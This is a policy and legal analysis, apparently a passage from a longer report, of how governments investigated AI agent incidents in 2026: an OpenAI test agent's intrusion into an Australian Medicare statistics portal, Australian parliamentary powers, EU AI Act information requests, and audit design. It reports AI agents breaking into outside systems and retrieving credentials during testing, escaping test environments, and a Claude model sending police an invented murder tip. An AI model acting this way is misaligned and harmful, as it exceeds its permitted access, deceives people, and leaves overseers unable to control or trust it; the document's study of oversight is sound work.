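The states can therefore request specific records identified by the invited review, including the reviewers' private report with its 100 or more verbatim quotations, OpenAI's comments on each draft, and the 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI has already gathered together. OpenAI could ask the states to keep its trade secrets confidential, but it could hardly claim not to know where the records are. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted that OpenAI had asked for the review and set its dates. Alabama and California are not bound by those dates, and the storage that OpenAI preserved on 5 July would be a sensible place for them to start.

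## An OpenAI agent in an Australian Medicare portal

When OpenAI searched its old records after the Hugging Face breach, it found that its agents had also got into other systems without the owners noticing. One was the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website where researchers look up totals for health spending and drug subsidies. No victim or reporter was asking about the intrusion, so OpenAI could decide when to tell Australia, whom to tell and how much to say.

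### How OpenAI found the breach

OpenAI trains and tests its models partly by giving them research questions to answer from published statistics. One question was about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which reproduces much of the company's statement. The experimental model, which OpenAI did not plan to release, lacked some of the safeguards in the public products. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. It then broke into the Medicare portal at around 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June, Information Age reports. Some accounts give the date as 18 June because it was still that day in the United States.

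OpenAI found the intrusion in mid-August, during a review that then covered billions of training and test runs. By October the review had reached 50 petabytes of data, which The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe* says a person would need 66 million years to read. AI models therefore do most of the sifting, working back through the records month by month for signs such as unauthorised changes to websites and the use of passwords or other credentials. The work uses about 7,000 specialised chips and costs more than US$500,000 a day, according to Information Age. By early October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations and planned to extend the review back to November 2025.

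The review can find only activity that OpenAI recorded and that its searches flag as suspicious. Australian agencies could check for gaps much as the Hugging Face reviewers did with OpenAI's transcripts. If an agency found ten visits by OpenAI's agents in its server logs and OpenAI's list contained only seven, the review would probably be missing a good deal elsewhere too. The check would not catch everything, because the agents reached the Institute of Health and Welfare partly through other companies' browsing and download services, so the institute's logs may show those companies' addresses instead of OpenAI's.

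### From a public inbox to the Prime Minister's office

The dates below come mostly from government emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament in November.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the incident internally by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
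| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal | 88 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office knows | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | 97 |

OpenAI's email reached a Services Australia inbox for security tips from the public at 2:42 a.m. Staff found it almost 36 hours later in a daily review. After the weekend they began checking whether the weakness was real, and the agency's head of information security told colleagues about "a potential vulnerability".

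The form of the notice probably slowed the response. The email said that an OpenAI model had used the weakness, but OpenAI presented it as a report of a "security vulnerability" and sent it where such reports usually go. A phone call to the government's cyber security coordinator would have been harder to mistake for a routine tip. The coordinator, the Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute all heard nine days after the email.

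Officials were not confident that they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing on 22 September, according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026). The company had offered a briefing in its email 12 days earlier. By the time Albanese announced the breach, the government had closed the portal and moved its data to more secure systems.

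OpenAI's account of whether the model had accessed credentials changed. In the email, its security team wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials. In its public statement of 28 September, OpenAI still said that the model had not accessed patient records, but listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. OpenAI may have discovered this in the meantime, or may have used the word "credentials" more narrowly in the email. In either case, a security team that relied on the email might have seen less need to change its passwords and keys.

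### Papers from the government's side

On 23 November, Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for Services Australia, tabled almost 100 pages of correspondence after a request from Fatima Payman, a senator from outside the governing party. Information Age describes it only as a request, so the procedure is uncertain.

The Senate usually seeks government papers through an order for the production of documents. If senators vote for the order, the minister must table the papers or give grounds for refusing, such as harm to national security. A minister can also table papers voluntarily and choose what to include. An order seems more likely here because Payman had used one before and the papers are awkward for the government, but this is an inference.

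An order does not guarantee full disclosure. When Payman obtained one about Australia's social media ban for teenagers, the government claimed that releasing some material would harm the public interest and handed over heavily redacted pages. This account comes from *Senate Speech* by Paul Scarr, who, as an opposition senator, had his own reasons to complain.

The Senate inherited the power to make these orders from Britain's House of Commons and issued more than a hundred between 1901 and 1906, according to The Point (2025), an Australian news and commentary site. Some orders stay in force for years, and one of them led to the public list of government contracts. A similar order could require agencies to publish the notices they receive from AI developers once the agencies have fixed the weaknesses.

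Whichever procedure Payman used, the papers came from the government's own files. They show what OpenAI sent, when it arrived and what officials did next, but they cannot show when someone at OpenAI first read the agent's log, who chose the public inbox, or whether anyone argued for calling sooner. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August but may have noticed it earlier.

The papers revealed most about the government. Albanese had complained that OpenAI took "way too long" to report the breach, but the messages showed how slowly the news then moved through the government, and that staff worried OpenAI might announce the breach before ministers were ready. An investigation set up by the government might not have dwelt on either point, whereas a senator outside the government had good reason to ask about both.

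### What a committee can compel

Australian parliamentary committees can usually summon witnesses and order them to produce documents, although most begin with an invitation. A committee cannot punish a refusal itself and must refer it to the relevant house of parliament. Under the Parliamentary Privileges Act 1987, a house can imprison a person for up to six months or fine them up to $5,000. It can fine a company up to $25,000, which is less than OpenAI says it spends on its review in an hour.

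A summons has little force over people abroad, because Australian officers cannot arrest anyone in San Francisco and US courts have no duty to enforce an order from a foreign legislature. A committee has more power over a company's Australian staff and over executives who visit the country. For example, a British House of Commons committee obtained internal Facebook documents in 2018 after Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, had refused to appear before it. The founder of a small software company that was suing Facebook had travelled to London on business, and the committee made him hand over documents that his company had obtained through discovery in California.

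Altman and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, received only written requests to appear. The requests came from a Senate inquiry into AI and data centres, chaired by the Greens senator Sarah Hanson-Young, ahead of a hearing on 1 October, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (2026). Five days later, the joint select committee on AI questioned OpenAI about the breach in a separate inquiry. Altman declined to appear, and OpenAI sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon.

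Under the 1987 Act, a litigant or prosecutor also generally cannot use what a witness tells parliament to prove a case against the witness or the company. This protection mattered less here than it might have, because OpenAI had already apologised outside parliament in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

### The hearing of 6 October

The committee had four days of hearings that week. It expected to hear from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft on the first afternoon, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). The committee spent much of that morning on whether AI companies should pay for the copyrighted work they train on.

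Kwon, who had flown in from the United States, called the breach "not super-sophisticated", said OpenAI's response "was not good enough", and accepted that the company should have told the affected organisations much sooner. Cumhuriyet's *OpenAI, Avustralya'da kırılan güveni yeniden kazanmak için çalışacak*, citing the Guardian, reports that he also accepted that OpenAI should have contacted officials directly, and said it had treated the breach as a technical matter.

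Services Australia had noticed nothing in 83 days, which supports his concession that the breach might otherwise have gone undiscovered. The concession also helped OpenAI a little by reminding the committee that the company had come forward on its own.

Most of his other claims depended on records that the committee did not have. He said that OpenAI knew of no further incidents involving Australian websites, and that the share of its computing power used to make models behave as intended had risen to a "low double-digit percentage". Members could press him on these claims, but they could not see the review's results or search terms. They had nothing like the snapshot from the crashed Tesla, which the plaintiffs in Miami used to disprove a sincere-sounding answer.

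Anthropic's evidence had a similar gap. Its head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said the company had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems. But he could not say whether customers had used its models to get into such systems, because Anthropic stores no data for some customers.

Orr also said that Anthropic would tell the authorities about an incident "within a matter of days, or sooner". That period starts only when the company detects the incident. Three days later, Anthropic disclosed that one of its Claude models had sent Philadelphia's police an invented tip about an unsolved murder during a test. Bot Mutiny reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

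### Whether OpenAI was right to establish the facts first

Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand the facts before speaking to the affected organisations. An ITPro article, *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, quotes the company as saying it had been "validating and investigating the facts".

This has some merit. A company searching billions of runs will find many suspicious-looking visits that turn out to be harmless. If it reported every one immediately, agencies would waste time on false alarms and might start ignoring the notices. OpenAI also had many organisations to contact.

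However, OpenAI could not establish all the facts alone. It said in its statement that its agents had found an exposed access key to a reporting system at the Victorian Agency for Health Information and used it to retrieve settings and survey totals. OpenAI could not say how much of that information should have been accessible, because that depended on the agency's rules. Services Australia could likewise have checked its server logs against OpenAI's account in August. Waiting made that harder, because organisations often delete old logs.

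The delay also left the portal open to anyone else who found the same weakness. OpenAI knew about the weakness by 12 August, but Services Australia could not start fixing it until the agency read the email 30 days later. A short warning in August would have let the agency fix the weakness sooner without putting any patient's privacy at risk.

OpenAI spent 29 days on the facts and still did not produce a reliable account, as the conflicting statements about credentials show. But it told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, when it knew less but Hugging Face already had a clue pointing to OpenAI. The difference suggests that a victim's own evidence speeds up notice more than a developer's certainty does.

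None of this proves that OpenAI delayed to protect itself. Its stated reason is plausible, and Kwon conceded that telling people early, "even with partial information", would have been better. Only OpenAI's internal messages from August and early September could settle whether it had other motives, and no Australian body is known to have obtained them.

OpenAI has since changed its practice and says it now errs on the side of notifying an organisation when its models may have exposed a weakness, even if the information they reached might have been public. This policy addresses most of the objections above, but it is voluntary.

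### The taskforce and a duty to report

Australia's laws on reporting breaches mostly apply to the organisation that was attacked or that holds the data, and often only when personal information is at stake. They were a poor fit for a foreign developer whose agent had taken no patient records. In September OpenAI itself said that the industry had no clear standard for reporting unintended model behaviour in training or testing, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. The statement came after Reuters reported a different incident that the company had not discussed publicly.

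The Australian government set up a taskforce to investigate the breach, review other cyber incidents involving AI and assess whether the law is adequate. The taskforce also has to explain why the country's security agencies missed the intrusion and determine whether OpenAI committed an offence. That offence may be hard to establish from the government's papers, because Australian computer offences usually depend on what a person intended and knew. Prosecutors would probably need records from OpenAI about who set the task, what they expected the model to do and whether they had seen earlier agents break in elsewhere.

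Government agencies also carried out a rapid review, and in November the government accepted 18 review recommendations, including one that officials should consider a reporting duty. Dedicated AI safety legislation is due in 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the committee that they would welcome a reporting duty, but this support commits them to little until someone defines what counts as an incident.

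That definition will determine whether the duty covers another case like this one. Triggers copied from California's law would probably exclude it. To cover it, the trigger would have to be unauthorised access itself, perhaps with an exception for trivial cases.

A reporting deadline would have shortened only part of the delay. New York's law will allow 72 hours to report the incidents it covers. If a similar rule had covered this breach and the 72 hours had started on 12 August, Services Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. But 54 days had already passed before OpenAI recorded the breach. To shorten that period, a law would have to make developers monitor their agents during training and testing, or review the records soon afterwards.

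Without such a requirement, a reporting duty could make developers less willing to search old runs, just as a duty to publish results can discourage testing. Australia could also reduce that risk by being more lenient with companies that find a breach themselves and report it promptly than with companies whose victims find it first.

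## The European Commission's first information requests to AI developers

The EU already has the kind of reporting duty that Australia is considering. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Commission could not punish developers that ignored this duty until its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, 12 days after OpenAI announced that its agents had been involved in the Hugging Face breach.

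### What the Commission can demand

The Act's strictest rules cover general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model falls into this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, unless the developer persuades the Commission otherwise. When enforcement began, the Commission listed loss of control and cyber offence among the risks it had in mind, according to Fortune (2026).

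Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk must test it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it from theft, and "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" serious incidents. These duties also produce records that the Commission can later request.

| Article | What the Commission can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand the documents the Act requires, and any other information it needs to judge compliance | The developer's own staff run the search |
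| 92 | Evaluate the model itself, with access that can include source code | Only if Article 91 has not produced enough, or to investigate systemic risk |
| 93 | Require changes, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | To order new safeguards, it needs serious concerns from an Article 92 evaluation |
| 101 | Fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | It must show intent or negligence, and hear the developer first |

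The fines in Article 101 apply to developers that break the Act's main rules, and also to those that ignore an Article 91 request, answer it incorrectly, incompletely or misleadingly, or refuse access to the model. For a company with €20 billion in sales, the maximum fine is €600 million.

The Commission has fined companies for misleading answers under other laws. When it reviewed Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp in 2014, Facebook told officials that it could not reliably match the two services' user accounts automatically. Two years later, WhatsApp announced that it might link users' phone numbers with their Facebook profiles. The Commission found that Facebook's staff had known in 2014 that matching was possible, and in 2017 it fined the company €110 million. It discovered the misleading answer only because Facebook later moved to link the accounts. An AI developer that gives a misleading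 answer about a test is unlikely to expose itself this way if it never repeats the test.

The AI Office can enter premises and interview people only when it is investigating AI systems, which are products such as chatbots. Its powers cover systems that a developer builds on its own model, according to a law-firm guide published by Mondaq. ChatGPT is such a system. The rules on models contain no inspection power, so whether officials could visit OpenAI's offices may depend on whether they are investigating the model or a product that uses it. An AI agent is arguably a system, because it combines a model with tools and instructions, but it is less clear whether a test agent that the company never offered to anyone would count.

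### Simple requests and requests by decision

EU competition law has long distinguished between simple requests for information and requests by formal decision. A company may ignore a simple request, but the Commission can fine it for an incorrect or misleading reply. If the request is made by decision, the Commission can also fine the company for an incomplete reply or for not replying, but the company can challenge the decision in the EU's General Court.

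This matters when a company leaves out information, as Cruise did in its crash report, which was false because of the omission. If a company did the same in reply to a simple request, the Commission would have to argue that the omission made the reply misleading, whereas if it had requested the information by decision, it would only need to show that something was missing.

Article 91 does not distinguish between simple and binding requests. It obliges a developer to supply what the Commission requests, and Article 101 allows fines for incomplete replies. Mondaq accordingly describes requests about models as binding and applies the distinction only to AI systems. But Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office's first letters to model developers were titled "Simple request for information". The German news agency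 dpa nevertheless described the requests as binding. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that the form of those sent to OpenAI and Anthropic is not public.

Under the Act's wording, a developer that ignored one of these letters would risk a fine. It could argue that it took the letter's title to mean an answer was optional, and a court might have some sympathy. If a developer refuses to cooperate, the Commission would be wise to send a formal decision before trying to fine it.

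### How quickly developers must report incidents

The Act does not put a number of days on "without undue delay". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) does. Developers can sign the Code to show that they comply with the Act, and those who do not sign must show it some other way. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed. The Code sets these deadlines for a first report, counted from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved:

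| Type of incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft or escape of a model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The five-day category matters most for AI agents, because the Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention cyberattacks. The trigger is broader than California's, which covers the theft of a model's weights only if someone dies or is injured. If the Code covered the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's report was due by 25 July. For the Medicare breach, it was due by 17 August at the latest, because OpenAI had recorded that incident by 12 August.

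OpenAI could argue that reading a portal of health statistics was not a "serious" breach, or that an attack on an Australian agency is outside the EU's remit. A report to Brussels would also have done little for Services Australia, because under the Code developers report to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities, but not to the victim. Unless EU officials had passed on the warning, Australia would still have depended on OpenAI's email.

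In the first report, the developer gives the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model involved and its response so far, but the root-cause analysis can come later. The developer must update the report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, then send a final version within 60 days and keep the related documents for at least five years. In 2025, NHTSA dropped scheduled updates from its car crash reporting, although Cruise had used one to correct its account. The European schedule gives developers similar chances to revise their first account.

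### The letters of August and November

Mätzler, whose firm represents some developers in the EU, dates the first requests to 24 August. Mondaq gives 29 August, which was a Saturday, so the earlier date is more likely.

The accounts also differ on how many companies received the requests. According to dpa, the Commission confirmed writing to more than 30 firms. Mondaq reports more than 30 in the copyright group alone, which consisted of companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, counted about ten companies in a safety group and about 20 in a copyright group, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Her figures add up to roughly the Commission's total, so Mondaq may have mistaken that total for the size of the copyright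 group.

The safety letters covered security, testing by outside experts, and how developers monitor their models' use after release. On security, *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Commission asked whether developers run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of. The Commission also sent the companies guidance on how outsiders should test a model. According to TVN24, Virkkunen explained that models had become so advanced that evaluating them was getting harder and took a great deal of expertise and time.

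She said on 9 October that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies that she did not identify. Constantin, citing a Euronews article, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had already volunteered documents about their incidents, but the AI Office found these insufficient.

Sources disagree on the date of the next round. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* reports that Virkkunen told four journalists in Lisbon on 9 November that the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about the incidents "last Friday", 6 November. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who said the questions were sent in October. Virkkunen's date is better evidence because she gave it on the record three days later. KultureGeek reports that each company had received two requests,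 which fits one in August and one in November. The October contact may have been informal, or Bloomberg's sources may have misremembered the date.

The November questions were much closer to what an accident investigator would ask. According to a Commission spokesperson, as summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. OpenAI had reported this itself in the safety document it published with its GPT-6 Astra model.

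KultureGeek reports that the Commission received the answers on 24 November, 18 days after it sent the questions. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies that month, or in January if the decision slipped. A Commission spokesperson said it had so far "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

The Commission can use Articles 91 and 92 without opening a formal investigation. If it opens one, it announces that it suspects a breach, and a fine becomes more likely. It may also provoke the US government, since President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

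By 6 November, 108 days had passed since OpenAI's first announcement about the Hugging Face breach. After 13 days, 15 states had demanded that OpenAI preserve its records, and after 30 days, Alabama had issued a subpoena about the breach. Articles 91 and 92 do not mention preservation notices. A developer that signed the Code must keep its documents about a serious incident, but it could go on deleting logs as usual if it did not regard the event as a serious incident.

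### What the incident reports left out

Virkkunen told the journalists in Lisbon that both companies had reported incidents as the Act requires. Even so, the Commission had no overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and companies, not only OpenAI and Anthropic, were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing.

Incident reports give a poor overall picture. A report on a single event may leave out how many test runs the developer searched or whether other agents had used the same weakness. The Code also lets developers cover several similar incidents in one report, which saves paperwork but can make incidents harder to count. Information requests give a better overall picture because the Commission can ask ten developers the same question and compare their answers.

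If the regulator learns of a case from the press, the company has not necessarily broken its duty to report. It may have judged that the event was not serious, or that the Act did not apply to a test. But companies make both judgements privately, which is a problem for the regulator. If they had to send a short note explaining each decision not to report an event, officials could check a sample of those decisions.

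The Code's deadlines do not limit how long a developer takes to discover an incident, and that time made up more than half of the delay in the Medicare case. The Commission's August questions about monitoring would not have addressed this, because they concerned models after release and these incidents happened during testing.

The Commission could also compare developers' reports with those from victims of attacks. The NIS2 directive, a separate EU cybersecurity law, requires many important organisations to give national authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning about a significant attack. If a hospital reported an intrusion that matched an agent's activity but was missing from the developer's list, the AI Office would know to ask about it. The comparison would still miss any omitted intrusion that the victim never noticed.

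### Whether the Act covers a model in testing

Developers have a serious argument that the Commission has no authority over these incidents. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used only for research before release. OpenAI never planned to release the research model behind about 95% of the agents on the message board, so on a literal reading the Act did not cover it.

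Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented the two companies' cases as a test of whether the EU's AI Act applies to lab incidents. Experts consulted thought it did not. According to Hardwareluxx, a Commission official disagreed, arguing that the Act can apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and affects the EU market.

The exemption has an exception for "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a planned trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, to gather data on whether it meets the rules. The attack on Hugging Face took place outside the laboratory, but it does not fit this definition because nobody at OpenAI planned to try out an agent on the company's servers. The official's argument about effects on the EU market is sensible as policy, but under its wording, the exemption does not depend on whether a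 test causes harm.

Article 55 and a recital give the Commission better arguments. The article requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", as well as from its release and use. In the recital, part of the introductory text that courts use to interpret the law, the legislators wrote that models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant obligations. Bloomberg's sources similarly described the case as a possible failure of risk assessment during internal research.

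That argument would not hold if the research model was never a general-purpose model in the Act's sense, because Article 55 would not have required OpenAI to assess the risks of developing it. The Commission could then try to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, which powered about 5% of the agents. If OpenAI was already selling Sol in the EU in July, the exemption for testing before release would not apply. OpenAI might answer that Sol played a small part, but the Commission would only need to show that OpenAI had failed to assess what Sol might do.

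The Commission may be entitled to the evidence even if it cannot fine the companies over the tests. Article 91 covers information it needs to assess compliance, and OpenAI must comply for the models it sells. How OpenAI contains agents in testing is some evidence of how well it secures those models. In competition cases, EU courts have allowed a request if the Commission could reasonably suppose, at the time, that the information would help it investigate a suspected breach. The Commission also needs some facts, such as which model did what, to determine whether the exemption applies.

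If the developers' reading prevails, the AI Act would not cover an agent that breaks into a company during an internal test, even though it would cover a weaker model on sale. Developers often use their most capable models internally before releasing them, so the exemption would apply at a dangerous stage. Computer-crime and data-protection laws would still apply, but they do not require developers to report anything to the AI Office.

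### How far a company must incriminate itself

EU law gives companies a limited right to refuse a question if the answer would prove that they broke the law. The leading case is Orkem v Commission (1989).

The Commission suspected Orkem, a French chemicals company, of fixing the price of plastics with its competitors, and ordered it by formal decision to answer a list of questions. Orkem objected that it was being made to testify against itself. The Court of Justice held that a company must hand over documents and supply facts, even if they help to prove its guilt, but that the Commission cannot force it to give answers that amount to admitting an infringement, because the Commission has to prove the infringement.

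The court therefore allowed questions about which meetings had taken place and who had attended. It struck out questions that would have made Orkem admit to taking part in an agreement to fix prices or share out sales, including questions about the purpose of the producers' measures.

The Commission could probably apply the same line to an AI incident, although no court has yet done so under the AI Act:

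- "How many of your agents reached systems outside your network between May and July?" is a question of fact.
- "Provide all messages sent by on-call staff on 27 June" asks for documents that already exist.
- "Which safeguards were switched off during the test?" is also factual, although the answer may be embarrassing.
- "Why did you fail to assess the risk adequately?" asks the company to admit a breach, and it could refuse to answer.

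The protection for documents is especially weak. In 2006, in a case about the graphite maker SGL Carbon, the Court of Justice confirmed that a company must produce existing documents even if they prove its guilt. The Commission can therefore obtain an engineer's message warning that a test was unsafe more easily than a new statement from the company admitting it. The English High Court made a similar distinction after the Shoreham air crash.

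The title of the August letters also matters for the protection against self-incrimination. In a 2007 judgment on the Italian steel company Dalmine, the Court of Justice held that a company cannot rely on this protection, known as the Orkem protection, against a simple request, because it was free not to answer. A developer that volunteers an admission in reply to a simple request may therefore be unable to take it back. This gives its lawyers a reason to answer narrowly, and the Commission may get a fuller account of the facts from a formal decision requiring answers.

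Individual employees have a broader right to silence than companies do. In DB v Consob (2021), an insider trading case, the Court of Justice held that a person can refuse to answer questions if the answers might expose them to a criminal or equivalent penalty. US law separates companies and people more sharply, since only individuals can refuse to testify against themselves.

Legal privilege is also narrower under EU law than in the United States. In competition cases, EU courts protect a company's communications with independent lawyers qualified in Europe if they were made for the company's defence. They do not protect advice from in-house lawyers, as the Court of Justice confirmed in Akzo Nobel in 2010. If the same rule applies under the AI Act, the Commission could demand memos that OpenAI's in-house lawyers wrote about the breach, which an American state probably could not get.

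### Evidence that nobody thought to request

A company only has to answer the questions it receives, so the Commission also needs ways to learn about things it does not know to ask about. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has opened a complaint tool, a channel for businesses that build on other companies' models, and a whistleblower tool. Employees can use the whistleblower tool anonymously and send documents through it. An engineer could tell officials about an internal warning, and the officials could then request it by date and author.

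EU law protects workers from retaliation if they report breaches of the AI Act, but it helps an engineer in San Francisco much less than one in Paris. California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers, but not those who go to foreign regulators. Most of the people who know about these incidents work in the United States, so the Commission may receive few reports from them.

Access to the models has also been slow. According to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026), the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 three months after Anthropic released it to selected partners. While European defenders waited, other organisations could already use the model's powerful hacking abilities to look for weaknesses. The Commission could not have used Article 92 to shorten most of the wait, because its powers began only in August.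 Using a model is also different from examining it, and ENISA's access does not give the AI Office the developer's logs or test results.

Voluntary access can change quickly. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not give Britain's AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release, then days later promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company.

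Hungary, whose minister Zoltán Tanács is promoting the idea, wants a law that would place an EU Frontier AI Safety Team inside laboratories while developers are still building and testing a model. *Tanács Zoltán* (Bede, 2026) reports that the team could slow or stop the work. A Hungarian paper from October also asked for independent evaluators with security clearance and a network of national contacts for when a developer loses control of a model, according to caleaeuropeana.ro's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*. Finland and Estonia have separately asked for an EU plan for responding to serious AI incidents.

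Such a team would address some of what Virkkunen described in Lisbon. Its members could see an alert on the day it appeared, before the company had decided whether it was reportable, and might notice an escape the company had missed. At OpenAI, they could have asked why the test continued after 27 June. But they would see only what they had time and permission to look at, and after months in the same office they might come to share the company's view of which risks were normal.

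The EU would also have to write a new law. Article 92 allows officials to evaluate a model in certain circumstances, but it does not let them work permanently in a company's offices, and the exemption for testing covers the period when the team would be working. Most of the laboratories are in the United States, where European officials can enter only with consent. The EU could make that consent a condition of selling in Europe. The US Food and Drug Administration similarly blocks imports from foreign drug factories that refuse inspection.

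Martino Lena argues that access alone would not be enough, because developers make judgement calls that look like technical steps. When OpenAI tested what Astra could do, the model sometimes refused dangerous tasks, so its real ability was unclear. OpenAI counted those refusals as successes, which risks overstating the danger but avoids missing it. The choice was defensible and OpenAI disclosed it, but an official could read the disclosure without noticing that it described a choice. She proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the stages at which such choices arise, and that developers record what they decided at each one and why. Companies might respond with standard phrases, but a regulator could still compare their answers and question any that differed.

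The AI Office needs people who can understand the developers' answers. It has more than 140 staff, and over 40 of them work in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The unit has about four staff for each of the ten or so companies that received the safety letters. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three campaign groups, along with members of the European Parliament and researchers, complained that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, including how much computing power a developer used and how its models scored in tests.

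## Independent audits and who chooses the auditor

A regulator without enough experts to check a company's claims can make the company hire someone to check them. Gujarat, a state in western India, has required this of polluting factories since 1996. In 2009 economists began a randomised trial there to find out whether the auditors' reports were accurate and whether different rules would make them more accurate.

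### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Under the old system, a factory chose and paid its own audit firm. The firm's staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants and sent a report to the factory and the state's pollution control board. The formal safeguards looked strict. The board recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate.

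Everyone involved thought the reports were unreliable. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the area, cost about 40,000 rupees (US$800 at the time). Factories reported paying 24,000 on average, and some people told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000. Auditors working at those prices often skipped measurements. The board reviewed the reports only cursorily, and factory owners sued unsuccessfully to have the audits abolished because the board did nothing with them.

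Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to change the system for a random half of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. Over two years they made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
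- Engineers from independent colleges re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings, unannounced and typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The researchers also sent engineers to plants that had kept the old system. The legal limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported that 7% of these plants exceeded it, but the engineers found that 59% did. Auditors reported 73% of readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the engineers found only 19% in that range. Inventing a number just under the limit was cheaper than measuring, and probably attracted less attention than inventing a very low one.

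Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported compliance in 29% of readings. The new system cut that rate by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants under the new system, so the improvement can't be due only to better firms joining it.

The plants also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), with most of the drop in water pollution. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, and the share of plants within the limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues link this pattern to the board's habit of saving its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for plants far above the limit. The average reduction is sensitive to a few extreme readings at plants under the old system. It shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations if the top 1%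 of readings are capped, although the researchers give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

The new system did not end false reporting. Auditors still put 39% of particulate readings just under the limit, when the true figure was 14%. The trial could not show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They argue that the changes depended on each other. An auditor could take a higher fee and keep inventing numbers if nobody re-measured, and a reputation for leniency would still win customers if plants could choose their auditors. According to 3ie, which funds evaluations of development programmes, the board responded to the trial by changing its rules to make audits independent.

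### How far the result applies to AI

An AI developer that chooses its own auditor has the same reason as a factory to prefer a lenient one. Even if the developer cannot pay more for a good result, the auditor has a reason to be lenient because it wants next year's contract. The Gujarat trial suggests that audit firms respond to this pressure even when they risk a legal ban for false reports.

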